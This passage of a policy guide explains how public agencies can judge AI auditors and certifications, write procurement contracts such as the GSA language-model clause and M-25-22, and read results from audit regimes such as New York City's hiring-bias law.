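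The certificate is still useful because a certified supplier should be able to produce version records and incident reports quickly. If an agency asks for them and gets nothing, it has learned a lot about the supplier. An assessor's own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is less relevant, because it covers how the firm manages the AI it develops or uses, such as an automated grader, and not how well it tests other companies' systems.

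| Subject of the certificate | What a valid certificate supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An organization's management | The organization follows a set of routines for its AI | How often any particular system is wrong |
| A product | The version examined met listed requirements | How later versions do, or the same version on other people |
| A person | The person passed an exam or showed relevant experience | Whether that person will do the work, and can find faults |

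Most credentials for individuals come from neighboring fields. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, for example, offers one in AI governance. Research for the UK government found that such schemes can teach some of the skills an AI auditor needs, but that there is no clear route into the job and firms rely on training their own staff. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) states that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist yet.

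### Who audits the ISO/IEC 42001 auditors

Certification bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, since July 2025. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. Under those rules, a certification body must manage threats to its impartiality and wait two years before certifying a management system it has advised on. It must also revisit each client at least once a year and repeat the full audit every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know and how long an audit should take.

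These rules deal with two of the failures in the chain, unqualified auditors and rushed audits. But a management audit is still not a test of the system, and an auditor can meet every requirement in ISO/IEC 42006 without running the screening system on an application.

Accreditation for this work is also recent. The Singapore Accreditation Council opened its program in February 2025, five months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, and UKAS was still running a pilot that September. A buyer should therefore ask which rules the accreditation body applied, and whether the certification body was already accredited when it issued the certificate. In Britain, buyers can look up accredited certification bodies in UKAS's CertCheck service.

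### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act provides for outside checks on individual systems, but on fewer than a buyer might expect. Notified bodies do these checks. They are organizations that a national authority has assessed and reported to the European Commission as fit to examine products before sale. A notified body can't have advised the supplier or helped develop the system. It examines the supplier's quality management and the system's technical documentation, and can run its own tests if it finds the supplier's tests inadequate. Its certificate lasts at most four years for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

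Suppliers can assess their own systems, without a notified body, in every listed area except biometrics, such as facial recognition. Even for biometrics, they can do so if they fully apply the EU's approved standards. Deciding who is eligible for public benefits is a self-assessed use, so the startup's eligibility tool could carry the CE mark, the sign that a product conforms to EU law, without any outsider having examined it. AI built into products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often do require a notified body.

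The rules for setting up notified bodies have applied since August 2025. The obligations that would create demand for their assessments were originally due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Buyers may have to wait some time before many suppliers can show them a notified body's certificate.

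### Why Britain is starting with people

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting firms.

Accreditation would probably help the benefits agency most, since it hires a firm. But few standards exist to accredit against, and the government thought it would be hard to write requirements that fit all assurance firms because their services differ so much. Certifying methods would make different firms' bias audits easier to compare. However, firms often combine several methods to suit a client, and best practice is still changing, so the government worried that certificates would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for cybersecurity products, it took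 an average of six months to a year, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

The remaining option was professional certification, which can build on existing training in fields such as data science and cybersecurity, but the government thought it was too early to set up a regulated profession. It wanted a code of ethics and an agreed set of skills first, then a certificate or register that might begin with AI auditors, whose work it regards as relatively mature.

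These are sensible reasons for moving slowly, but certifying auditors won't solve all of a buyer's problems. A well-trained auditor with a bad method, or without access to the system, will still produce a bad audit. A firm can also advertise two certified auditors and send somebody else.

The consortium that is supposed to build the profession started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs it. techUK, which leads its industry advisory group, says the consortium has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills that different roles require and map what information assessors need from clients. In late 2026, the professional certificate was still a later step. techUK represents companies that build and deploy AI. Future assessors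 will examine some of these companies, so it will matter how much influence they have over the code.

### Singapore's accredited testers and AEF-1

Singapore decided to accredit AI testing firms without waiting for a profession to form. It announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme on May 18, 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The foundation, a subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, runs the program, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. It has since launched the program and accredited its first testers.

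Singapore could move faster partly because its program is narrower, covering only firms that test generative AI applications. The AI Verify Foundation already had guidelines for such tests. It had also watched testers at work in its "sandbox", which pairs them with companies that use AI and had supported tests of 30 applications by May. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists criteria that include technical competence in the specific tests a firm offers, a relevant track record, sound finances and enough staff to do the work. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

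The first version of the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", dates from December 2025. The standard bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology, helped write the standard. SecureBio groups its own commitments under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

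| | Singapore's program | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a firm qualifies | A foundation under a government authority | The evaluator, by adopting the standard |
| Type of work | Tests of generative AI applications | Independent evaluations, mainly of advanced models |
| Main concern | Can the firm do the tests it sells? | Can the evaluator work and report freely? |
| Largest gap | Independence from clients is not among the published criteria | Competence is not among the five headings |

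An accredited Singaporean firm could therefore be skilled but too close to its client, and following AEF-1 doesn't guarantee that an independent evaluator is good at statistics. A tester from the firm Asenion said at the foundation's May event that accreditation would also demonstrate independence, so the assessment may cover more than the list suggests. A pledge to follow AEF-1 is an attestation that a buyer has to check like any other. SecureBio makes this fairly easy because it publishes its practices in detail and discloses in each public report whether it received funding.

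The AI Verify Foundation warns buyers that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that tests don't cover later updates or risks from connecting the system to other software. The program wouldn't help the benefits agency choose a firm to test its screening system, because that system isn't generative AI, but it might help the agency choose one to test the assistant that drafts letters.

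Some American states are also starting to recognize assessors. Kalkar and colleagues explain that California's new laws let organizations earn a state designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, and also require AI auditors to register by 2029. Registration is much weaker evidence of competence than a designation the organization had to earn. Connecticut plans a pilot with up to five organizations.

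Any accreditation scheme needs a way to catch firms whose work gets worse after they qualify, and yearly renewal may catch them too late. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body review a random sample of past audits, as well as high-stakes audits and those that drew credible complaints. Firms with serious failures would get no new assignments. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit recognition to defined types of work, so that a firm qualified to evaluate AI tutors couldn't automatically assess cybersecurity. All four belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation and may benefit from a larger market for it, but their rules would also place more demands on assessors.

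### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

Where accreditation is missing, a buyer may choose a well-known firm instead. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to do an independent assurance review of its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that automatically penalize jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025.

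Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. In October, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

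The department may be right, because a false reference doesn't prove that the analysis of the software was wrong. But if nobody at Deloitte had looked up the references, readers had little reason to assume that somebody had checked the rest. The problem was one of competence, with no obvious connection to who paid. Deloitte is one of the world's largest professional services firms, with far more specialists and internal procedures than most assessors, yet neither it nor the department caught the errors. Anyone who had looked up the references before publication would have found the problem within hours.

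This case shows that a firm's size and reputation are poor substitutes for reading its work, though one case can't show how common such errors are at large firms.

### What a buyer can check without accreditation

The agency should ask each firm for two complete past reports on similar systems, at least one of them unfavorable, and have someone look for errors in them. That person should look up ten references, recalculate the percentages from the raw counts and check whether the tests support the conclusions. If a client won't release a report, the firm can remove names and confidential details. The agency should also ask what the firm has had to correct. SecureBio, for example, promises to publish errata. If a firm has done many audits and claims it has never made a mistake, it probably isn't checking for them.

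To check the method, the agency can ask for a short test plan before it signs anything. A good checklist for the plan is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten government members. An evaluator should set its aims in advance, check automated grades against human ones, and explain why the chosen tasks measure what it wants to know. If it changes the test along the way, it should record each change, the reason and the effect on the results. The guidance is for automated tests of language models and doesn't cover red teaming or the interpretation of results, but most of these points apply equally well to the screening system.

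Governments can also ask a firm what it can't test. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator can correctly apply a method that can't support the conclusion, and they want evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists. A good firm might answer that it can measure wrong flags but has no dependable way to predict how caseworkers will behave in two years, which is a better answer than saying it can test everything.

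The proposal should name the people who will do the work, the hours each will work, and what each did on the past reports. For the screening system, the agency needs at least a good statistician and someone who understands benefits cases. If one firm doesn't have both, two can work together, with one responsible for the result. After the Deloitte case, the agency should also ask which parts of the report the firm will write with AI and who will check them.

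The best evidence about an assessor comes from a trial on a system whose faults the agency already knows, similar to the planted-behavior trials for tools that inspect language models. The agency could plant ten faults in a retired version of its screening system. For instance, the system might flag every application from one office, use a different cut-off from the one in its documentation, or come with a test report based on applications that were also in its training data. Each firm would get the same files, the same access and two paid days.

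If the pass mark is seven out of ten planted faults, and the faults are about equally hard to find, a firm with an 80% chance of finding each one would pass about 88% of the time, and a firm with a 40% chance would pass about 5% of the time. The trial is therefore good at weeding out weak firms but much worse at ranking strong ones, because a firm that finds eight of the ten faults could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The agency should also count false alarms and include a second system without planted faults.

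Firms may send their best people to a trial and others to the job itself. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing test cases into routine work, as forensic laboratories do, so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests. The agency can do this during the real audit by adding 20 old applications, each with a deliberate error such as a wrong date or a duplicate record. If the final report mentions none of these errors, the agency should find out why before it relies on the rest of the report.

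## Building the checks into purchasing and contracts

The benefits agency now has a precise claim, a test and an assessor it trusts, but these won't do much good if it uses them only after signing a contract. An agency has the most influence over a supplier before it signs and the least once its staff depend on the product.

### From first approach to exit

| Step | What the agency produces | Who decides | Common mistake |
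|---|---|---|---|
| Define the need | A page on the problem, the current error rate and the improvement that would justify a purchase | The head of the benefits service | A supplier's demonstration defines the problem |
| Check the supplier's record | Notes on past customers, enforcement cases and incidents | The purchasing officer | The agency calls only the references the supplier picked |
| Invite offers | A tender that asks for the seven-part claim, raw counts and past test reports | The purchasing officer and the team that will use the system | The tender asks for "safe and explainable AI" |
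| Run a trial | A plan with a pass mark and an end date, then a report | An official with no stake in the project | The trial goes on because nobody decides to end it |
| Score the offers | A score sheet that excludes systems that failed | A panel with a caseworker and a statistician | A low price makes up for a failed test |
| Sign | A contract with the claim and the rights to check it | The head of the agency, with legal advice | The supplier's standard terms replace the agency's |
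| Monitor | Regular test results and a log of changes | A named contract manager | Nobody has time to do it |
| Renew or leave | A decision paper six months before the contract ends | The head of the benefits service | The agency starts too late to switch |

Agencies can easily skip the first step, because suppliers often contact them before they have thought about what they need. Suppose most of an agency's overpayments happen because people report income changes late. A monthly text message might prevent more of them than a screening system would, for much less money, but the company selling the screening system has no reason to suggest it.

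*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-22, sets out a similar sequence for US federal agencies. Before researching the market, an agency brings together people from fields such as purchasing, security, privacy, civil rights and law. They list the risks and make an initial judgment about whether the use is "high-impact". That category includes AI whose output is the primary basis for decisions that significantly affect people's access to important government services. An eligibility tool would almost certainly qualify, and the screening system might.

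When checking a supplier's record, the agency should talk to at least one customer who stopped using the product. It should also search for enforcement cases. A hospital that looked up Pieces Technologies in late 2024 would have found the Texas settlement, a good reason to ask how the company defined a "severe" hallucination. A startup has no record to check, but the agency can give it a more demanding trial instead of excluding it.

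M-25-22 encourages agencies to describe the result they want and let suppliers propose how to achieve it. It also requires agencies to test the proposed systems before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". This helps an agency that doesn't know enough about AI to write detailed technical requirements, but the agency still has to know what result would count as success.

The trial plan should state what happens on the last day. A sensible default is to switch the system off unless a named official signs an extension. The agency also has to keep its old process running during the trial. Amsterdam was able to end its Smart Check pilot and go back to its caseworkers, which would have been much harder if the city had moved them to other jobs when the pilot began.

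A scoring formula can force an agency to buy a system that fails the agency's own test. Suppose price counts for 70 points and the rate of wrong flags for 30, and the best offer on each measure gets full points while the others get a proportional share. A system that costs €300,000 and wrongly flags 8% of sound applications would get 85 points. A system that costs €400,000 and wrongly flags 4% would get 82.5. The agency would have to buy the first system, even though it exceeds the agency's 5% limit on wrong flags. The agency can avoid this by excluding every system that fails the test, then comparing prices among the rest.

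After signing, someone needs paid time to manage the contract, and many governments don't provide it. M-25-22 requires terms that let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example quarterly or twice a year. Where practicable, agencies should also decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, such as higher costs or worse performance. These criteria are much easier to agree on before people have spent years defending the project. The memorandum also applies when an agency exercises an option to extend an older contract, so a renewal is a chance to add rights that the original lacked.

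### Terms that keep a claim checkable

A good test result is weak evidence about a system that the supplier has since changed, so the contract has to let the agency keep checking. The US General Services Administration's clause on language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, for example, provides contract language for many of the necessary rights. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the clause took effect on October 19, 2026, although contracting officers could use it earlier and can also add it to existing contracts.

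The clause covers language models, chatbots, agents and similar tools that the government buys, when the language model is a material feature and handles government data. An American version of the benefits agency could use it for its letter-drafting assistant. The screening system isn't a language model, so the agency would have to write its own terms for that system, based on M-25-22.

#### Testing and audit

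Under the clause, the government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that this right covers the system as deployed and configured for government users, and that the contractor must make "best efforts" to provide the necessary tools. An agency can therefore test the version its staff will use instead of relying on tests of a special version.

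M-25-22 also requires agencies that run independent evaluations to use data they have defined themselves. This data should resemble the data in actual use and stay hidden from the vendor. An agency may let the vendor do the testing when that is more appropriate, but it must monitor the testing closely and demand results detailed enough for someone to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

The agency needs a separate right to inspect records and interview staff, because automated tests can't show who approved a risky update or whether another customer reported the same fault. It should also extend its rights to any assessor it appoints and to the public auditor, subject to confidentiality. The supplier can reasonably object to an assessor that competes with it, but should not have a general veto.

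#### Notice of changes

The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less accurate. The report must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects. As Zava points out, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. A supplier that never tests its updates may therefore have nothing to report. If a supplier updates the model on March 1 and notices on June 1 that its answers have become worse, it could report the change on June 8 and still be on time, although caseworkers would have been using the worse model for over three months.

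The agency can partly solve this problem by rerunning a fixed set of cases every week. It can also require notice before every planned model change, even if the supplier expects no harm. GSA's June draft required 30 days' notice of planned material changes.

A contractor replacing a model must make "reasonable efforts" to let the government try the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. An agency that already has a test ready can work within these periods, but they are short for one that still has to assemble test cases and find people to score answers.

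The contractor may not control the schedule either. If another company retires the underlying model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available. Zava gives the example of a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire this version on November 30. An agency that bought the model through a contractor could have heard a week later, leaving 54 days to test the replacement. M-25-22 also encourages agencies to make the vendor return to the previous version if a new one fails to meet the performance standard, but a contractor can promise this only if it can still get the old version.

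#### Records and incidents

The clause requires the contractor to summarize the intermediate steps that the system records, such as which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved, and to make the summary available through a documented software interface. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Agencies should use this wording in their own contracts so that nobody later presents an activity log as proof of why a model gave an answer.

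Incident reporting is harder to get right, because the word "incident" often means a security breach. The GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of the clause, required contractors to report a confirmed or suspected incident under the federal information security law within 72 hours of discovering it, and then to provide daily updates. The final clause also gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An assistant that misstates a benefit rule to 500 applicants might not trigger either duty. The agency should therefore write its own definition of an incident, for example any fault that could have changed the benefits of ten or more people. The definition should also cover faults that other customers find in the same version.

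#### Publication

M-25-22 prohibits contracts that stop an agency from sharing a vendor's test methods or results internally, but it doesn't give the agency a right to share them with the public or another government. Under GSA's first draft, the government owned its benchmarks and test data but had to keep the contractor's confidential documents secret unless the law specifically required disclosure.

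The benefits agency can write a clearer rule that lets it publish which version it tested, the method, the raw counts and the result, after giving the supplier ten days to point out factual errors or trade secrets. The rule can also let the supplier publish a reply. The agency should keep the test cases private so it can reuse them and to protect applicants.

#### Suspension and exit

The final clause lets the government suspend use of a language model at any time. This right is only valuable if the agency has another way to do the work. The agency should also agree with the vendor in advance on whether it keeps paying during a suspension, since the prospect of a long billing dispute could make officials reluctant to suspend use.

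If the government ends a contract because the contractor broke it, the contractor may owe the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, the contractor would pay at most $100,000, so if removal cost $180,000, the agency would have to cover the remaining $80,000.

When the contract ends, the contractor must delete government data and anything it built specifically for the government, including fine-tuned models, backups and derivatives, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects applicants' privacy but could also destroy evidence needed if someone contests a decision two years later. Before the deletion, the agency should export the inputs, model version and output behind each decision in a format that other software can read.

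Suspension and deletion do not help people the system has already harmed, so the contract should also require the supplier to help identify everyone affected by a fault, rerun their cases and pay for corrections where the supplier caused the problem. Without this term, a wrongly investigated applicant may have to wait while the agency and the supplier argue over who pays to identify the people affected.

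### What changed between GSA's drafts

GSA published three versions of its AI data-safeguarding clause in about seven months. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two, dated March 6 and June 17.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI a contractor provided or used in performing the contract | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Language model products that the government buys, but not contractors' internal tools |
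| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | A duty to ensure that the model follows them | Reasonable efforts to make answers accurate and objective |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Cost of removal after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap that the contracting officer fills in | A cap of 25% of the affected order |
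| Responsibility for other companies | The contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate duties for four types of company | Best efforts to vet subcontractors, with duties passed on to those that handle government data |

GSA also removed two terms from the March draft that could have weakened suppliers' safeguards. One gave the government a license to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose", and the other prohibited systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. Together, they might have let an agency demand outputs that the supplier considered unsafe.

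Suppliers' most serious objection was that the clause made them responsible for models they don't control. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The March draft would have made this company responsible for its AI provider's compliance, even though it had clicked to accept the provider's standard terms and could not negotiate them.

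The June draft let contractors show that they had done their part by either passing the requirements on to the companies behind the model or getting signed attestations from them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argue that neither option would work, because large AI providers don't change their terms or sign statements for individual customers. The Coalition, which represents companies that sell to the government, wanted GSA to accept existing documents such as security certifications instead. Those documents would be cheaper to obtain, but a security certificate can't show whether a model's answers are accurate or whether a new version made them worse.

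Larger companies also objected. Palantir sells data platforms that can run other companies' models. It called the idea that it could meet the standards for models outside its control "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption," according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no authority to issue it. Nvidia warned that the clause would exclude models that anyone can download, because their publishers may have no relationship with the government and never see its data.

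The final clause mostly reflects Nvidia's argument that obligations should follow the data. It requires contractors to pass its terms on to subcontractors that handle government data, and it no longer classifies companies by role. For other companies' models, the contractor's main duty is to make best efforts to vet its subcontractors, though the contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause.

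Requiring suppliers to make "best efforts" seems a reasonable compromise, although the term leaves room for disputes. Suppliers can't force a large AI company to reveal its training data, but they can choose another model, test their own configuration and warn customers about changes. A contract can make those duties firm and require only best efforts for the rest. If the AI company then refuses to provide something the agency considers essential, the agency should be able to end the contract without a penalty.

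Suppliers also wanted clearer limits on what a failure would cost them. The June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes. The Coalition complained that the draft didn't define how long contractors would have or what counted as a failure to fix the problem, and suggested allowing 30 or 60 days. It also objected that the draft left the cost cap blank, so a company couldn't calculate its risk before making an offer. GSA's fixed 25% cap addresses that complaint.

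The Coalition called terms in the neutrality requirement, such as "neutral, nonpartisan", subjective and asked for testable criteria. GSA removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles", although contractors must still provide related documents on request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah", according to Will.

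The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could interpret this phrase in very different ways. She has a point, because the phrase is as hard to test as the word "safe" in the screening company's brochure. An agency that wants to use this right fairly should publish the types of questions it will ask, the scoring rule and the pass mark, but keep the actual questions private.

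The Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy nonprofit, considers the final clause a significant improvement. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, also sees many improvements but expects some terms to discourage technology companies from selling to the government. GSA says it revised the clause to reduce duplicate paperwork, clarify duties and make the terms more workable for commercial suppliers. The current version is a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and GSA plans formal rulemaking with another round of comments. It is too early to know whether agencies will use their new testing rights or whether suppliers will send useful notices.

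### Other templates

Governments in Europe and Australia have also published model clauses, so the benefits agency doesn't have to write its own from scratch. The EU's model clauses come in a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The full version follows the AI Act's requirements on subjects such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The clauses are voluntary and leave matters such as payment and liability to the main contract. An agency that attaches them to a weak contract could therefore have a right to detailed documentation but no useful remedy if the documentation reveals a fault.

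The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's model clauses distinguish buying an AI system from buying a service that the supplier uses AI to provide. That distinction would have been relevant to Deloitte's review for the Australian government, since the department was buying a report, not software. M-25-22 similarly tells agencies to consider when suppliers should disclose AI use that the government might not expect.

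IEEE 3119, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the steps of buying AI: defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and its product, negotiating the contract and monitoring the result. It is most useful to an agency that has never bought AI and needs a procedure to follow. Model clauses help most once lawyers start writing the contract.

| Template | Main use | What the agency still has to add |
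|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | A sequence of steps and a list of subjects for the contract | Exact wording and pass marks |
| GSA's clause | Contract wording for language models | Its own tests, and terms for other kinds of AI |
| EU model clauses | Contract wording in line with the AI Act | Payment, liability and local performance limits |
| Australian model clauses | Contract wording for AI systems and for services that use AI | Tests and limits for the particular use |
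| IEEE 3119 | A procedure for high-risk purchases | Legal terms and the agency's own thresholds |

The agency has to decide how many wrongly flagged applicants are acceptable, because none of these templates can set that number for it. If the agency leaves the number out, excellent audit rights will help it document a dispute over whether the system is good enough but won't resolve it.

### Offers that skip the tender

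Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and found that cities often acquire AI outside the conventional procurement process. Employees may accept a free trial, use a donated tool or buy a license too cheap to require competing offers. A supplier may also add AI to software the city already has, as one did with GSA's building maintenance software.

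These routes are a problem because many checks begin with a tender or a contract. M-25-22 applies to contracts that follow a formal invitation for offers, and GSA's clause goes into those invitations and contracts. A tool that an office accepts for free may therefore fall outside both, even if it handles the same personal data as a product that costs millions.

Free offers can also leave agencies dependent on products they later have to pay for. In 2024, ProPublica reported on Microsoft's offer to give federal agencies free security upgrades and consultants to install them, which followed a White House meeting in 2021. When the free period ended, agencies had to pay to keep the upgrades, and replacing them would have been costly and disruptive. Former Microsoft employees told ProPublica that the company had expected this. Microsoft said its goal was to support an urgent government request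 for better security. Both accounts can be true, since the upgrades may have made agencies safer and made it harder for competitors to win their business.

Similarly, in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of chatbot access for $1. Smaller suppliers now offer discounts too. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reports that the Maryland company will offer agencies discounted software licenses and pilots until September 30, 2028. Agencies can plan more easily for a discount with a published end date than for a free trial with no stated price afterwards.

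The benefits agency should estimate what an offer will cost after the free period. Suppose the startup provides its letter-drafting assistant free for six months and then charges €30 per user per month. With 2,000 staff, the agency would then pay €720,000 a year. It should treat the offer as a purchase of that size from the beginning, because once 2,000 people have learned to use the assistant, a competing product would have to be much better or cheaper to replace it.

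Small purchases can add up. If 12 offices each buy a €9,000 license, the agency spends €108,000 without anyone examining the purchase as a whole. A shared register of AI tools would reveal this, as long as staff can add an entry in a few minutes and don't expect to be punished for it.

Agreements with nonprofits need similar attention. The nonprofit with the free audit framework might ask the agency to sign a memorandum of understanding. These agreements often involve no payment and may never reach the purchasing office. After two years, the agency's forms, records and training could follow the framework, and the nonprofit could begin charging for updates. The memorandum should let the agency keep using the version it has, publish its findings and end the arrangement at any time. If the nonprofit places a specialist in the agency, that person should have no role in choosing the agency's next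 framework.

A free trial may be the cheapest way to get good evidence, and a startup without government customers may have no other way to prove itself. Banning free trials would mainly protect established suppliers. The agency can instead require a short form before anyone uses a free or inexpensive tool. The form would state the tool's purpose, the personal data involved, the pass mark, the end date, the later price and the name of the person who can switch it off. Any tool that could affect somebody's benefits would go through the same tests as a purchased one.

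### Matching the checks to the risk

The cost of these checks falls hardest on small suppliers. If five companies each spend €20,000 preparing evidence for a tender, the four that lose get nothing in return. Large companies can accept such losses as a normal cost of business, but a startup may decide not to compete. The trade group ACT (2026), which represents app developers, welcomed GSA's decision to exclude common commercial products and minor uses of language models from the June draft.

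The agency can reduce the burden by asking every bidder for the one-page claim and only the two best for detailed evidence. It can pay both finalists to take part in the trial. It can also accept results from another agency's test of the same version, if the applicants and settings are similar enough, and spend its own money on testing the differences.

The depth of the checks should depend on what a mistake could do to people, not on the price or the supplier's size. For the benefits agency, a rough scale might look like this:

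| Use | Possible harm from a mistake | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Searching public guidance for caseworkers | Lost time | Read the model card and try 20 real questions |
| Drafting letters that caseworkers review | A misstated rule that the caseworker misses | Check citations and edited letters, and repeat the tests for new versions |
| Answering applicants directly | Wrong advice that no official sees | The same tests, human review of a random sample and an easy way to report errors |
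| Choosing whom to investigate | Needless investigation of people who did nothing wrong | A full test and live trial, an outside assessor and all the contract rights described above |

For the screening system, most of the work is establishing which applications are sound. To get 1,000 sound applications, the agency has to investigate about 1,075. If each investigation takes two hours, that is 2,150 hours. A test with 5,000 sound applications would take about 10,750 hours, or more than six people working full time for a year.

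The smaller test is enough to catch a very bad system, since one that wrongly flagged 10% of sound applications would have practically no chance of passing. At an agency with 40,000 applications a year, such a system would cause about 1,860 more needless investigations annually than a system at the 5% limit, and waste about 3,720 more hours. If the smaller test kept the agency from buying it, the hours saved would make up for those spent on the test in about seven months, even without counting the harm to applicants.

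The larger test mainly helps a supplier whose system is slightly better than the limit, since such a system could easily fail the smaller test by chance. It might therefore be fair for the agency to pay for the first 1,000 cases and let a supplier that narrowly fails pay for a larger test on new cases. The agency should offer this to every bidder in advance and set the pass mark to account for the second attempt. It should also subsidize the extra cases for small companies, since otherwise richer suppliers could buy more precise results.

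Some suppliers will find even modest requirements too expensive. That is a good reason to simplify the process for a tool that searches public guidance. But if a company can't afford any credible test of a system that selects people for investigation, it may not be ready to sell that system, however promising the product is.

The agency also has to reconsider the risk when staff find new uses for a tool. Caseworkers may start asking the letter-drafting assistant whether an applicant is eligible. The supplier hasn't changed anything, so none of the notice requirements would apply, but the assistant now needs the checks for an eligibility tool. The contract manager should regularly ask caseworkers what they use the assistant for and look at a sample of their requests.

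## What happened when governments required or piloted AI audits

New York City, Australia and Singapore have each tried some of the checks that the benefits agency is planning. New York required employers to have outside auditors examine their hiring software. Australia had staff in 21 government agencies assess their own AI projects using a common framework. Singapore paired 16 testing firms with 17 organizations that use generative AI. None of the three schemes included a way to measure how many faults the checks missed, so they are better evidence of the obstacles to auditing than of how well audits work.

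### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took full effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers city agencies as well as companies. Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) says the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

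An employer can keep using a tool that does badly in the audit, because the law sets no minimum result. The law's supporters expected publicity to lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers to demand better tools from vendors.

The audit centers on a figure called the impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects, divided by the share of the most-selected group. Suppose a tool screens 400 applicants for a job:

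| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 200 |
| Advanced to an interview | 80 | 68 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 34% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 34 / 40 = 0.85 |

The law requires auditors to calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio of 0.85 is above that threshold.

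A small group's ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. If a tool selects 40% of a large group and is just as likely to select members of a group of 50, the smaller group has about a 10% chance of a ratio below 0.8. An audit that covers ten such groups will probably contain at least one low ratio even if the tool treats everyone alike. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some false alarms, but it also means audits often contain no results for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

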